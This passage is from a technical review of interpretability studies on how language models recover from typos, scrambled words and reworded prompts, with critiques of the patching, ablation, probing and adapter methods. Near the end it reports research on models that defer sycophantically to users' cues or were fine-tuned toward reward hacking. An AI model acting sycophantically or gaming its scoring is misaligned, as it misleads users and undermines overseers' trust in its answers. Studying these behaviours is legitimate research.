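where s is the neuron's average activation on each version, measured at the altered word and just before the answer. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the misspelling more than to an odd split. The 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores are "typo neurons". For attention heads, a similar score compares how widely each head spreads its attention, and the 1.5% with the largest changes are "typo heads". Most of these spread their attention more widely when the text contains a typo.

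The researchers then set the chosen neurons' outputs, or the chosen heads' attention, to zero. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of random neurons or heads. The table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy each model lost from zeroing the typo components than from zeroing the random ones. A negative number means that zeroing the random components lowered accuracy more.

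| Model | Typo neurons, clean text | Typo neurons, misspelt text | Typo heads, misspelt text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14 | 14 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 6 | −5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2 | 3 | −34 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18 | 15 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10 | 10 | −7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 13 | −1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 15 | 20 | 47 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 7 | 12 | −3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 6 | 11 | 1 |

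The typo neurons matter more than random neurons in every model, but almost as much for clean text as for misspelt text. The average extra loss is 11.6 points on misspelt definitions and 10.6 on clean ones, and only three of the Qwen models show a clearly larger loss on misspelt text. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that these neurons probably also help with grammar or word structure in general, and on these numbers that seems to be their main role.

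The results for heads are even less clear. Switching off 1.5% of heads at random reduced Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on misspelt definitions from 90% to 10%, but Qwen 2.5 3B's only from 92% to 88%. The researchers ran each experiment once, so the comparison depends heavily on which heads the random draw included. In all three Llama models and the two largest Qwen models, both ablations left accuracy below 20%, so there was little room for a difference between them.

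The selection method also can't distinguish components that correct typos from components that typos disrupt, as Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge. In Gemma 2 9B, one of the selected heads normally responds to sentence boundaries, and they judge that the typo disrupted it rather than that the head corrected the typo. In the 9B and 27B Gemma models, more of the typo neurons were in early layers when the model got the answer wrong, which also suggests that some of these neurons were disrupted by typos.

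### Scrambled words

Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, studied how three Llama models handle words whose inner letters are out of order, which people can often read. From passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, they chose words of at least ten letters that the tokenizer keeps whole. They shuffled a varying share of the letters between the first and the last, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", for instance. Their score is the same cosine similarity as Busigin and Pinter's canonicity, but they computed it at every layer and used a scrambled word instead of a split one.

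The similarity generally rises through the layers. It ends close to 1 when a quarter of the inner letters are shuffled, but reaches only about 0.5 when all of them are. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the similarity for heavily scrambled words falls again in later layers. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model then treats them as different words.

The surrounding text made little difference, since replacing every other word in the passage with an underscore lowered the similarity only slightly. However, only the words before the scrambled one could have affected it. The result may also depend on the choice of long words, which readers and models can often identify from their letters alone. Tsuji and colleagues argue that typo neurons in the middle layers use the wider context, but they infer this from where the neurons are and didn't test it by removing the context.

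Wei and colleagues also added up the attention from a word's last piece to all the pieces of the word, including itself. This total rises the more the word is scrambled, and a few heads contribute much of it. In the smallest model, two heads in the first layer attend to the pieces of scrambled words but not noticeably to intact words, and three heads in the last layer attend to both. The researchers interpret these heads as specialised for processing a word's form.

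However, an intact word is a single token here, so its total has one term per head, while a scrambled word's total has several. Some of the increase could therefore come from having more tokens, regardless of spelling. The correctly spelt but oddly split definitions that Tsuji and colleagues used would be a suitable control. Wei and colleagues didn't switch off any of the heads, so it isn't known whether the models need them to recognise scrambled words.

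### Combining removal with restoration

Qwen2.5-7B answers most questions correctly even when they are split into single characters. Removal tests suit models like this better than restoration tests, which require inputs the model gets wrong, because they use inputs it gets right. Removal also acts on the state the model has built from those characters, rather than one copied from another run.

Removal results are hard to interpret because many kinds of damage lower accuracy, as the randomly chosen heads show. Far fewer changes bring back a specific correct answer, so general disruption is a less likely explanation for a successful restoration. Restoration could also resolve the ambiguity about typo neurons if a researcher ran the model on the misspelt definition with a neuron set to its value from the clean run. A rise in accuracy would mean the misspelling had been disrupting the neuron,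 while a fall would mean the neuron's response to the misspelling had been helping the model.

A researcher could also combine the two methods on a prompt like the one about France, subtracting "France" from the character positions and then adding an equal amount of the direction for "Italy". If the model then answered "Rome", that would show that the direction carries the country's identity into the answer. If the model kept spreading its guesses over many cities, the subtraction had probably damaged more than the word, or the model reads the country from some other part of the state.

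## Restoring clean states in misspelt and corrupted prompts

When a prompt has typos or missing words throughout, many tokens change at once, and the model has to answer a whole question instead of identifying one word. Two 2026 studies tested restoration on such prompts. Garg and Beck measured which positions matter at each depth. Labiosa and colleagues tested whether restoration works in the layers where the clean and corrupted states differ most, and whether a small trained correction works in the same layers.

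### How a corruption's effect moves through the prompt

Garg and Beck trained two small transformers to continue number sequences such as 46, 47, 49, 52. Both models have attention but no MLP blocks, and the larger one has ten layers and 4 million parameters. They saw only intact sequences in training. At test time, the researchers overwrote 10% to 90% of the numbers with zeros or other numbers and scored the models on predicting the number that continues the intact sequence. The researchers also tested five instruction-tuned language models, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B, on science questions, commonsense questions and reading comprehension.

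For each corrupted prompt, the canonical states were restored at one layer in two separate runs, first at every position where the token had changed and then at every position where it had not. The score was the average absolute change in the correct answer's logit per restored position.

After the first layer of the ten-layer model, restoring clean states at changed positions had about 20 times the effect of restoring them at unchanged positions. By layers 3 and 4 (counting from 0), unchanged positions had the larger effect, and restoring the changed ones soon did almost nothing. In the late layers, nearly all the effect came from the last position, where the model produces its answer. That position had 17 times the effect of the other unchanged positions. The large language models showed the same shift, at a depth that varied with the task. The researchers patched these models only at every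 fifth layer and the second-to-last, so the depth of the shift is known only roughly.

Most of this shift is inevitable, because the effect has to start at the changed tokens and finish at the last position. But the depth at which the reversal occurs depends on training. Other positions had picked up the relevant information before the halfway point, although the model could have left it at the changed positions until the final layers and then moved it to the last position in one step. The reversal also remained when Garg and Beck left out the last position, which suggests that some of the information passes through intermediate positions before reaching the last one.

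The shift may have nothing to do with repair, because patching between two intact sequences with different answers would probably produce the same shift. The main score also ignores sign, so a patch that lowers the correct answer's logit counts as much as one that raises it.

### Removing attention heads

Garg and Beck also tested whether particular heads in the ten-layer model are responsible for its robustness. They made four, six or all eight heads in one layer at a time attend equally to every position up to the current one. The table gives the accuracy on sequences with some numbers set to zero, averaged over the choice of layer.

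| Numbers set to zero | No heads changed | Four heads | Six heads | All eight heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 68.3% | 65.3% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

They conclude that the model doesn't depend on any group of heads within a single layer. The averages support this fairly well at 10% corruption but less well at 30%. At 30%, changing all eight heads lowered accuracy by an average of 2 points over ten layers, which could mean a loss of 20 points in one layer and none in the others. The study's standard deviations match the spread of individual right and wrong answers, so they don't show how much the effect differs between layers.

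The altered heads still bring in an average of the earlier positions, so the test removes their selectivity but not all the information they carry. The test also changes only one layer at a time, so it can't detect heads in different layers that substitute for each other.

### Predicting which prompts will fail

Patching and head ablation are interventions, so their effects on the output are causal. Garg and Beck also looked for signs of failure in the hidden states, and those results are correlational.

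A trained probe predicted whether a large model would answer a corrupted prompt correctly, using only the state at the last position after the first layer. Its average AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, was between 0.75 and 0.80 for each of the five models (0.5 is chance). Depending on the model and task, the 10% of prompts with the highest risk scores contained between 16% and 33% of all failures.

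This could help decide which answers to check, but the probe may not be detecting a failed repair. These figures pool prompts with different amounts of corruption, and another probe could tell corrupted prompts from intact ones almost perfectly, so the amount of corruption is probably easy to detect too. The failure label also depends only on the answer to the corrupted prompt, so some failures may be questions that the model gets wrong even when they are intact.

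In the ten-layer model, the cosine similarity between the corrupted and canonical states at the last position predicted success with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.95, even among prompts with the same amount of corruption. By the final layer, the similarity was about 0.95 for successes and 0.40 for failures. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because the final state at that position determines the answer. In the large models, cosine similarity predicted success less well and often barely separated successes from failures.

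### Failure and nonlinearity

Garg and Beck then examined how the correct answer's logit responds as the state at the last position moves away from its canonical value. Let h be the canonical state, h + e the corrupted one, and g the logit as a function of the state. For a fraction α of the full change, a linear approximation gives

g(h + αe) ≈ g(h) + α ∇g(h) · e

where ∇g(h) is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the logit changes with each coordinate. The researchers inserted the intermediate states into the canonical run and compared the actual logit with this prediction. At a quarter of the full change, the prediction was close for successes and failures alike. At the full change, the error in the final layer was six to eight times as large for failures.

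Each insertion is a partial disruption test, so its effect on the logit is causal. The link between nonlinearity and failure is a correlation across prompts, and larger changes could explain it. In the last layer, the full change inserts the state that produced the corrupted prompt's answer, so failures are mostly prompts on which this insertion greatly weakens the correct answer. A larger shift can also increase the approximation's error.

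Garg and Beck reject this explanation because the ratio of the two groups' errors grew from about 2 at a quarter of the change to about 4 at the full change. They argue that a difference in the size of the change would keep the ratio constant, whereas curvature would make it grow. But the leading term of the error is

½ α² eᵀHe

where H describes the curvature of g. The factor α² is the same for both groups, so it cancels when one error is divided by the other. Curvature of this kind therefore also predicts a constant ratio.

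The growth in the ratio of failed to successful prompts' errors must come from higher-order terms, and larger changes in state can produce it too. Suppose the error at distance s is s² + s³ for every prompt, and the states of failed prompts move twice as far as those of successful ones. If the successful prompts' states move a total distance of 1, the ratio rises from 4.8 at a quarter of the change to 6 at the full change. A better test would compare failures and successes whose states moved equally far.

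Fine-tuning provides some further evidence. After training on sequences with half their numbers set to zero, the ten-layer model stayed at 50% accuracy with up to 90% of the numbers corrupted, compared with 40% before. Its accuracy on intact sequences barely changed, and its logits responded more linearly to corruption. However, fine-tuning altered every weight, so the greater linearity could be a side effect of whatever made the model more robust.

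### Where states diverge and where restoring them helps

Labiosa and colleagues worked with maths word problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems that models solve by writing out their steps. They added typos, scanning errors, irregular spacing, random capitals, speech-like substitutions or homophones. They measured the divergence at layer l as

1 − cos(h̄(l), h̄′(l))

where h̄ and h̄′ are the canonical and perturbed states, each averaged over all positions. Averaging means that the two prompts don't need to have the same number of tokens.

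In Phi-3.5-mini and Gemma-2-9B, divergence starts high and falls by a fifth to three fifths by the last layer. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it starts low and grows with depth for every perturbation except homophones. The growth is stronger in larger models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, divergence in the deepest third of the network is 1.6 times that in the shallowest third, compared with 4.1 times in the 14-billion-parameter model.

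The researchers then inserted the canonical state at one layer at a time and counted how many failed answers became correct. Restoration worked best at layers 1 to 8 in Phi and at layer 1 in Llama. The table gives the rank correlation between restoration and divergence across each model's layers. "Full restoration" is the share of failures corrected by patching every layer.

| Model | Full restoration | Correlation between divergence and recovery |
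|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 100% | −0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | −0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | at most 65% | −0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | +0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | +0.39 |

Only Phi and Llama meet the requirement that full restoration rescue at least 80% of failures. In both, restoration works best where the states diverge least. Gemma doesn't follow this pattern, which Labiosa and colleagues attribute to unreliable patching. The 95% interval for Gemma's correlation between divergence and restoration runs from −0.43 to +0.83, so the data hardly constrain it.

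The negative correlations are also based on little data. Neighbouring layers have similar values, and the study estimates that each model's layers provide only as much information as three to five independent observations. A perfect rank correlation in either direction would occur by chance 1.7% of the time with five observations (2 of 120 possible orders) and a third of the time with three, so the reported p-values below 0.001 are hard to accept.

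A negative correlation is also unsurprising in Llama, where divergence rises with depth and the benefit of restoration falls. Any two measures with opposite trends across the layers would correlate negatively. In Phi, divergence and recovery are both reportedly high in the early layers, which would suggest a positive correlation. The reported −0.88 makes sense only if divergence drops sharply at the start and then climbs.

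### Why full restoration fell short of 100%

Restoring the whole prompt at every layer should bring back the canonical solution, but every model except Phi fell short. Labiosa and colleagues describe low recovery under this full patching as a sign that the procedure is unreliable for that model. Their other suggestion, that a perturbation's effects may be spread across layers, can't explain the shortfall, because patching every layer would undo those effects wherever they occurred.

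Misaligned tokens are a more likely cause, since typos and spacing errors often change the token count. The patch might also miss some positions or interfere with the tokens the model generates. The study doesn't specify which positions it patches or how it handles prompts of different lengths, so it's unclear which of these is the cause. The first layer could also introduce error, because its stored keys and values still come from the perturbed embeddings if the patch replaces only layer outputs.

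The 80% rule is a useful check, but the threshold is arbitrary. Llama passes although full restoration leaves a tenth of its failures uncorrected, and whatever causes those failures may affect some single-layer patches more than others.

It's also unclear which prompts the recovery percentages cover. The study defines recovery as the share of failed answers that a patch corrects, so an unpatched run would score zero. Yet it describes Phi's recovery as crossing a baseline at layer 18. That baseline could be the score for random patches, or the sample could include prompts the model already answered correctly despite the typos. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, the highest and lowest scores match 69 and 22 out of 84, the number of prompts the model answered correctly in canonical form. If the sample included answers that were already right, a low score could mean that the patch had made some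 of them wrong.

*Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026), a study of similar maths problems, shows why a ceiling check is needed. The researchers changed the names or number formats in GSM8K problems (for instance, "$5" became "5 dollars"), then restored the states of the changed tokens one layer at a time. This recovered 43 of 60 failures in Llama-3-8B, 3 of 60 in Mistral-7B and none of 60 in Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that failures are confined to a few layers in Llama and spread out in the other two models.

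But if the token positions in the clean and corrupted prompts line up, restoring the changed tokens' clean states at an early layer should correct many failures in any model. Han and colleagues don't report a full restoration, which would show whether their patches worked. Versions of the same two models also failed the 80% rule. The low scores may reflect the patching procedure as much as the models.

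### Training a correction

Labiosa and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to correct the damage at a given depth. They trained LoRA adapters, which add small trainable matrices to a model's frozen weights, on perturbed problems with the clean solutions as targets. Each adapter usually covered a block of five layers. The table gives the resulting change in accuracy on perturbed problems, in percentage points, averaged over six kinds of perturbation and three training runs.

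| Adapted layers | Phi-3.5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 (8–11 in Qwen) | −5.3 | −7.8 | not trained |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (20–23 in Qwen) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 (24–27 in Qwen) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

Almost every adapter made the model worse at the task it was trained for, and only Llama's deepest adapter improved accuracy by as much as a point. Mistral's adapters reduced accuracy at every depth, though one no longer did so when the researchers lowered the learning rate. The adapters had little effect on Gemma.

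The researchers conclude that the layers identified by their diagnostics are the worst places for an adapter, but their results only partly support this. In Phi, restoration worked best at layers 1 to 8, where adapters lowered scores by about one point, while adapters at layers 10 to 14 caused the largest loss. In Qwen, layers 8 to 11 were the worst, but the researchers had identified them with a measure based on weights and gradients, not by restoration. The Llama results fit the conclusion best, because restoration still helped at layers 5 to 8 and adapters at layers 5 to 9 lowered scores by 6.4 points. However, when the researchers later trained a new set of adapters, those at layers 10 to 14 lowered Llama's scores even more, by 12.2 points.

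The losses look like general damage from training and may have little to do with typos. Adapting every layer lowered accuracy on canonical problems by 8.1 points in Phi, 14.1 in Qwen and 11.4 in Llama, close to the losses on perturbed problems. Training adapters in the same way on canonical problems would show how much of the loss comes from fine-tuning itself.

An error in an earlier version of the experiment had hidden these losses. The researchers had cut the models off after 100 tokens, which left many solutions without a final answer and favoured adapters that made the model write less. One adapter seemed to raise accuracy by 7.3 points under this limit, but lowered it by 3.5 points when the limit was 512 tokens.

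### Disrupted computation or inherited repair

Labiosa and colleagues attribute the harm from early adapters to "cascade disruption", in which an error introduced in an early layer passes through all the later ones. Adapters can introduce such errors because they have to learn a correction and apply it to every input, whereas a restored state is exactly right for one prompt. To test this explanation, they ran the adapted and original models on canonical problems and compared their states. The states matched exactly before the adapted layers and diverged in every layer after them. The total divergence was largest for the earliest adapters.

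The first part of that result holds by construction, because an adapter can't affect the layers before it. The early adapters' total is larger partly because more layers come after them in which differences can add up.

The explanation also wrongly predicts that adapters in layers 0 to 4 reduce accuracy the most. In Phi and Qwen, they reduce it far less than adapters in the middle layers do. Across six adapter positions in each of four models, the rank correlation between total disruption and the change in accuracy was between −0.43 and −0.66. All four correlations have the predicted sign, but none is statistically significant.

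Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch normally affects everything in later layers. Restoring the state at layer 1 therefore works much like correcting the typos. This explains the restoration results more simply, without assuming that anything went wrong in the early layers.

If the patch covers only the prompt, restoring a later layer has less effect because more layers keep their perturbed keys and values. The results for Qwen2.5-14B fit this explanation. Restoring a single layer in the first third of the network rescued 73% of failures on average, compared with 42% in the last third. Restoring the last layer rescued only 26%, not much more than random patches did. At that depth, a patch to the prompt can directly correct only the first token of a long solution. The best single layer, which rescued 82%, was in the middle of the network, and the explanation doesn't predict this. But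 picking the highest of 48 scores from a small sample would exaggerate any such peak.

On this account, the restoration and adapter results are compatible, because the restored state already contains the intended spelling, while an adapter would have to infer it from the typos. Success with one therefore gives little reason to expect success with the other at the same layer. But the account doesn't explain why adapters did the most harm in the middle layers. Inserting random changes of equal size at different depths could show whether the middle layers are simply more sensitive to disturbance.

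Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had already found, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, that restoration is a poor guide to where to change a model. They used causal tracing, the method Meng and colleagues had used on "The Space Needle", to locate 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly. They then edited the weights at various layers to make the model output something false instead. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8%. Like the adapters, these edits changed the weights, whereas the tracing had changed activations for a single prompt.

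Training early layers isn't always harmful. Han and colleagues recovered 25 of 222 failures by fine-tuning only layers 3 to 5 of Llama-3-8B. They also trained the model to bring the perturbed states closer to the canonical ones, which the main adapter experiments did not do. But the two studies scored their results differently. Labiosa and colleagues measured accuracy over all the test problems, so their scores drop when an adapter makes a correct answer wrong. Han and colleagues measured recovery among the problems that had failed before, which may leave out such losses.

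### Reworded political statements

Opinions about policy often lack the obvious canonical form and correct answer that a misspelt maths problem has. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, asked four Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models to rate, from 1 to 7, their agreement with 239 policy statements. They reworded the statements in ways that kept the meaning, such as using the passive or starting with "It is", and in ways that reversed it, such as adding "not".

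Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning shifted the smallest model's ratings by about 0.6 to 1.2 points on average, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 points for repeated sampling of the same prompt. The original wording served as the standard, but a passive sentence is no more damaged than an active one, so a researcher could equally well treat the passive version as the standard and try to restore its rating.

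The restoration score was

R = 1 − W(original, patched) / W(original, reworded)

where W is the average distance that probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution of ratings into the other. Since rewording often changes the number of tokens, Huang and colleagues patched only the last position. Restoring the whole output of a middle or late layer worked best, and restoring only its attention or MLP output did much less.

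The depth at which restoration starts to work roughly indicates when the rating forms at the last position, but not where the model first responded to the wording. Huang and colleagues make the same distinction, describing these sites as sufficient for restoration, not as the origin of the shift. The results look similar for all the rewordings, which they take as evidence of a largely shared mechanism. But every difference that affects the rating must eventually reach the last position, so patching only there could make quite different mechanisms look alike.

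A patch can also get a moderate score without restoring the original opinion. If the model's rating is 6 for the original prompt, 2 for the reworded prompt and 4 after patching, R is 50%, but the model has only become neutral. In the larger models, patching the attention or MLP output mostly made the model neutral in this way.

For the statements with reversed meaning, the researchers patched only pairs where the model had correctly reversed its rating. These patches insert the state from a different statement rather than repair a damaged one, so a high score means that the patch made the model give the wrong rating for the statement in its prompt. These were the only pairs tested in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B, because rewordings that kept the meaning rarely turned agreement into disagreement. All the evidence about restoring a rating after a harmless change of wording therefore comes from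 the two smaller models.

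## Whether matching outputs and matching representations go together

A researcher can compare the answers or the internal states of a perturbed run and the canonical run. The two comparisons often disagree. Each can show a match or a mismatch, so there are four possible combinations at any site.

| Answer matches | State matches | Possible explanation | Intervention that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
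| Yes | Yes | The model repaired the input and used the result | Swap in the state for a different word and see whether the answer changes |
| Yes | No | The model reached the answer another way, or the difference is irrelevant | Put the perturbed state into the canonical run and see whether the answer survives |
| No | Yes | A later component lost or overrode the information | Restore later components one at a time and see which brings the answer back |
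| No | No | The damage reached this state and may explain the wrong answer | Restore the state and see whether the answer returns |

An exact match at every position would guarantee the same next token, so if a wrong answer follows a matching state, the match must be partial. It may cover only some positions or only a property that a probe can read, or it may be close but not exact.

Two very similar representations can still produce different outputs. Suppose a model's answer depends only on whether the second of two coordinates is positive. The states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 but give opposite answers, while (1, 1) and (10, 1) have a similarity of only 0.77 and give the same answer. Among Busigin and Pinter's split words, some of the best-rebuilt ones led to a different top prediction from the intact word, and some of the worst-rebuilt ones led to the same prediction.

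### Why many states give one answer

The model's top answer is the token with the highest logit. If h is the normalised final state at the last position and u_t is the output embedding of token t, the model answers "wood" whenever

(u_wood − u_t) · h > 0 for every other token t

The states that satisfy these inequalities fill a whole region of the space, so two runs with the same answer can have quite different final states.

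Matching the probabilities of all tokens is a much stricter requirement. A vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the state has coordinates, so two runs with identical probabilities will almost always have the same normalised final state. But this applies only at the last position after the last layer. Earlier layers can hold different states that lead to the same final one.

### Training a model to agree with itself

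Researchers can fine-tune a model to make its outputs agree, then check whether its internal states also agree. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 3 billion parameters to answer a question the same way however it was worded. The study used 11 classification datasets with 4 to 15 prompt templates each. The models learned from their own majority answers rather than from a fixed target, such as the clean solutions on which Labiosa and colleagues trained their adapters.

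For each question, the model first answers under all V templates. If no answer gets more than half the votes, training skips the question. Otherwise the majority answer c becomes the target, and the first term of the loss raises its probability under every template:

L₁ = −(λ / V) Σ log p(c | template v)

The templates that favour c most confidently then form a reference group, and q̄ is the average of their output distributions. A second term pulls each remaining template s towards that average:

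L₂ = w · mean of KL(q_s ‖ q̄)

Here q_s is the model's distribution over the whole vocabulary as it produces the answer, and λ and w are weights. A third term pulls the members of the reference group towards one another. If all the templates already agree confidently, only the first and third terms apply. Hejabi and colleagues call this a representation alignment loss, but all its terms compare outputs, not hidden states.

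In Qwen2.5-3B, the chance that two templates gave the same answer rose by 11.6 percentage points on average. For templates of the same question, the average cosine similarity between final-layer states just before the answer rose on 10 of the 11 datasets, and by 0.040 on average over all 11. The table shows five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Agreement before | Agreement after | Similarity before | Similarity after |
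|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI R1 | 52.3% | 78.9% | 0.879 | 0.897 |
| HellaSwag | 50.9% | 77.0% | 0.873 | 0.929 |
| WinoGrande | 68.9% | 77.3% | 0.805 | 0.975 |
| RTE | 85.1% | 93.4% | 0.947 | 0.988 |
| CB | 46.7% | 50.3% | 0.895 | 0.874 |

Similarity would also rise if the model gave every question nearly the same state. To check for this, Hejabi and colleagues averaged each question's states over the templates and grouped the questions by their correct label. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the average distance from a question to the centre of its group fell from 0.022 to 0.018. The distance between the groups' centres rose from 0.028 to 0.032, so the model still separated the labels. The three ANLI datasets showed a similar pattern.

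On four multiple-choice datasets, the distance within groups grew instead, for example from 0.032 to 0.081 on StoryCloze. Labels in these datasets give only the position of the right option, so there is no reason to expect questions with the same label to be close together. The growth is still evidence against collapse, because different questions moved apart while different wordings of the same question moved closer.

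The rise in similarity doesn't show that similar states caused the agreement. Similarity was measured in the state from which the model computes the first token of its answer, so training that matches output distributions tends to make this state more similar directly. The similarity doesn't have to reach 1, because templates can use different words for the same answer.

The gains in agreement and similarity are also barely correlated across the 11 datasets, with a rank correlation of about 0.12. On CB, agreement rose while similarity fell. Training with L₁ alone, which has no term that compares templates, raised agreement by 11.7 points, as much as the full method did. Hejabi and colleagues don't report how training with L₁ alone affected the hidden states.

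A causal test would run the trained model on a prompt whose answer changed with training, and replace its state at a middle layer with the original model's state. If the old answer came back, the new answer would depend on what training had changed up to that layer. If the new answer remained, the trained model's later layers would be enough to produce it without those earlier changes.

Answers can also agree and still be wrong. The WiC task is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The untrained Qwen model had a majority answer for 99.6% of the validation questions, but those answers had an F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses) of 1.2 out of 100. Training raised agreement on the test questions from 85.0% to 87.0%, while the average F1 score fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

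### Training the internal states to match

The same approach works with internal states as the target. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general objective as

L = E[d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))]

where τ₁ and τ₂ are two versions of an input x, f is either the model's output or some internal state, and d measures the difference between them.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared the two choices of f. Many of the perturbed prompts contained a misleading cue, such as a user's stated preference for a wrong answer. Models that defer to such cues are called sycophantic.

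The first test restored internal states in Gemma 2 2B. The unpatched model avoided the suggested wrong answer 49% of the time. Restoring the canonical prompt's states at every layer raised this to 86%, and restoring only layer 20 raised it to 65%. Much of the remaining 14% may be ordinary error, since a model that gets 42% of four-option questions wrong and spreads its mistakes evenly would choose the suggested option 14% of the time without any cue.

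Irpan and colleagues then trained models in two ways. Output training fine-tuned a model to give its own clean-prompt answer when it saw the misleading prompt. Activation training minimised

E[‖h(i, l) − h₀(i, l)‖²]

where h is the state on the misleading prompt and h₀ is the original model's state on the clean one. The average covers all layers and the tokens that the two prompts share at the end.

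The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally, but output training increased the distance between the activations, and activation training hardly reduced the loss that output training minimises. Answers can therefore become similar without the activations moving closer together overall. The distance counts every coordinate equally, however, so the activations may have converged in the few directions that carry the cue while moving apart in others. The result for activation training is less surprising, because the output loss depends on the exact wording of a response, and a model can stop deferring to the user without reproducing its clean response word for word.

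Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two methods, one that matches activations inside the MLP blocks and one that matches attention weights. They found that all three internal methods work through a shared linear pathway in the residual stream, while output training learns a different direction. When a user rejected Gemma-3-27B's answers up to 20 times in a row, output training almost eliminated the model's distressed-sounding replies, but all three internal methods made them more common.

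Both kinds of training also depend on how good the canonical run is. Africa and Mani applied them to models they had first fine-tuned to misbehave. Activation training reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) by 55.2 points on average but increased sycophancy by 18.8 points. They attribute the increase to the sycophantic models often giving sycophantic answers to clean prompts too, so that training reinforced the sycophancy. A restoration test has the same limit because it can only restore what the canonical run contains.

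### A decodable count and a wrong answer

The opposite mismatch occurs when a probe can read the right answer from a model's internal representations but the model outputs the wrong one. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how many times "apple" appears in a space-separated list that repeats it ten times. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14 and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8. Two larger Qwen models answered correctly.

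Venkatesh trained linear probes to predict the count from the state at the last position, using 13 lists of 3 to 15 words. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probes explained more than 99% of the variation in the count at every layer after the embeddings. Venkatesh then tracked the answer with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate state into logits as if it were the final one. In the 1B model, the top number was 12 before the layer 14 MLP and 8 after it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the layer 22 MLP introduced 14, layer 24 replaced it with 10, and the layer 26 MLP brought 14 back.

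Venkatesh then replaced these MLP outputs with zeros or with the block's average output on lists of different words. The table shows the models' answers.

| Words in the list | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, unchanged | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 14 MLP set to zero | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, layer 26 MLP set to zero | 8 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
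| Llama-3.2-3B, layer 26 MLP set to its average | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

In the 1B model, zeroing the block never corrected an answer, and it made the one correct answer wrong. It changed nothing for the ten-word list. These results only weakly support the claim that the block overwrites a correct count, especially since the number the block replaced was 12, not 10. The right answer was among the five most probable tokens at that depth, but the experiment doesn't show that the model would have output it.

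The 3B model gives better evidence. When the layer 26 MLP's output was replaced with its average, every answer was within one of the true count, and three of the six were exactly right. That average was the same for every list, so the information that made the answers vary must have come from elsewhere in the model.

The probes may have been reading the length of the prompt rather than a count. Every extra "apple" makes the prompt one token longer, so a probe could get the right number from a state that encodes only length. Lists of a fixed length with varying numbers of apples would separate the two. The input to the layer 14 MLP must differ between lists of different lengths, because the probe reads the count almost perfectly at that layer. Venkatesh argues that the input is the same for all of them, because the logit lens gives 12 for every list from 8 to 15 words. But the count probably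 lies in directions that the logit lens doesn't convert into the right number.

Llama-3.2-3B answers correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separate the words. A researcher could therefore run a more decisive test by taking the layer 26 MLP output from a comma-separated list of 12 words and inserting it while the model reads a space-separated list of 10. An answer of 10 would mean that the model's own count was available but the original MLP output was blocking it, while an answer of 12 would mean that the patch supplied the answer.

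### Counting letters

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* reports a similar gap for questions such as how many times "p" occurs in "apple". On 10,000 prompts with answers from 1 to 3, most models did little better than guessing. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

The study trained a separate linear probe for each letter and tested it on words outside its training set. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was above 90% in the early layers for single tokens and above 80% at the last token of a word. Accuracy stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. The correct count could be recovered with the probes even when the model's answer was wrong.

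A probe for "p" could succeed because the state encodes the word's spelling, even if the model never counts anything. A useful control would probe for letters the prompt didn't ask about. If the probe could read the count of "l" in "apple" just as well when the question was about "p", it would be reading stored spelling, not an answer the model had worked out.

To find where the answer goes wrong, the researchers used the logit lens and tracked

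P(the model's answer) − P(the correct answer)

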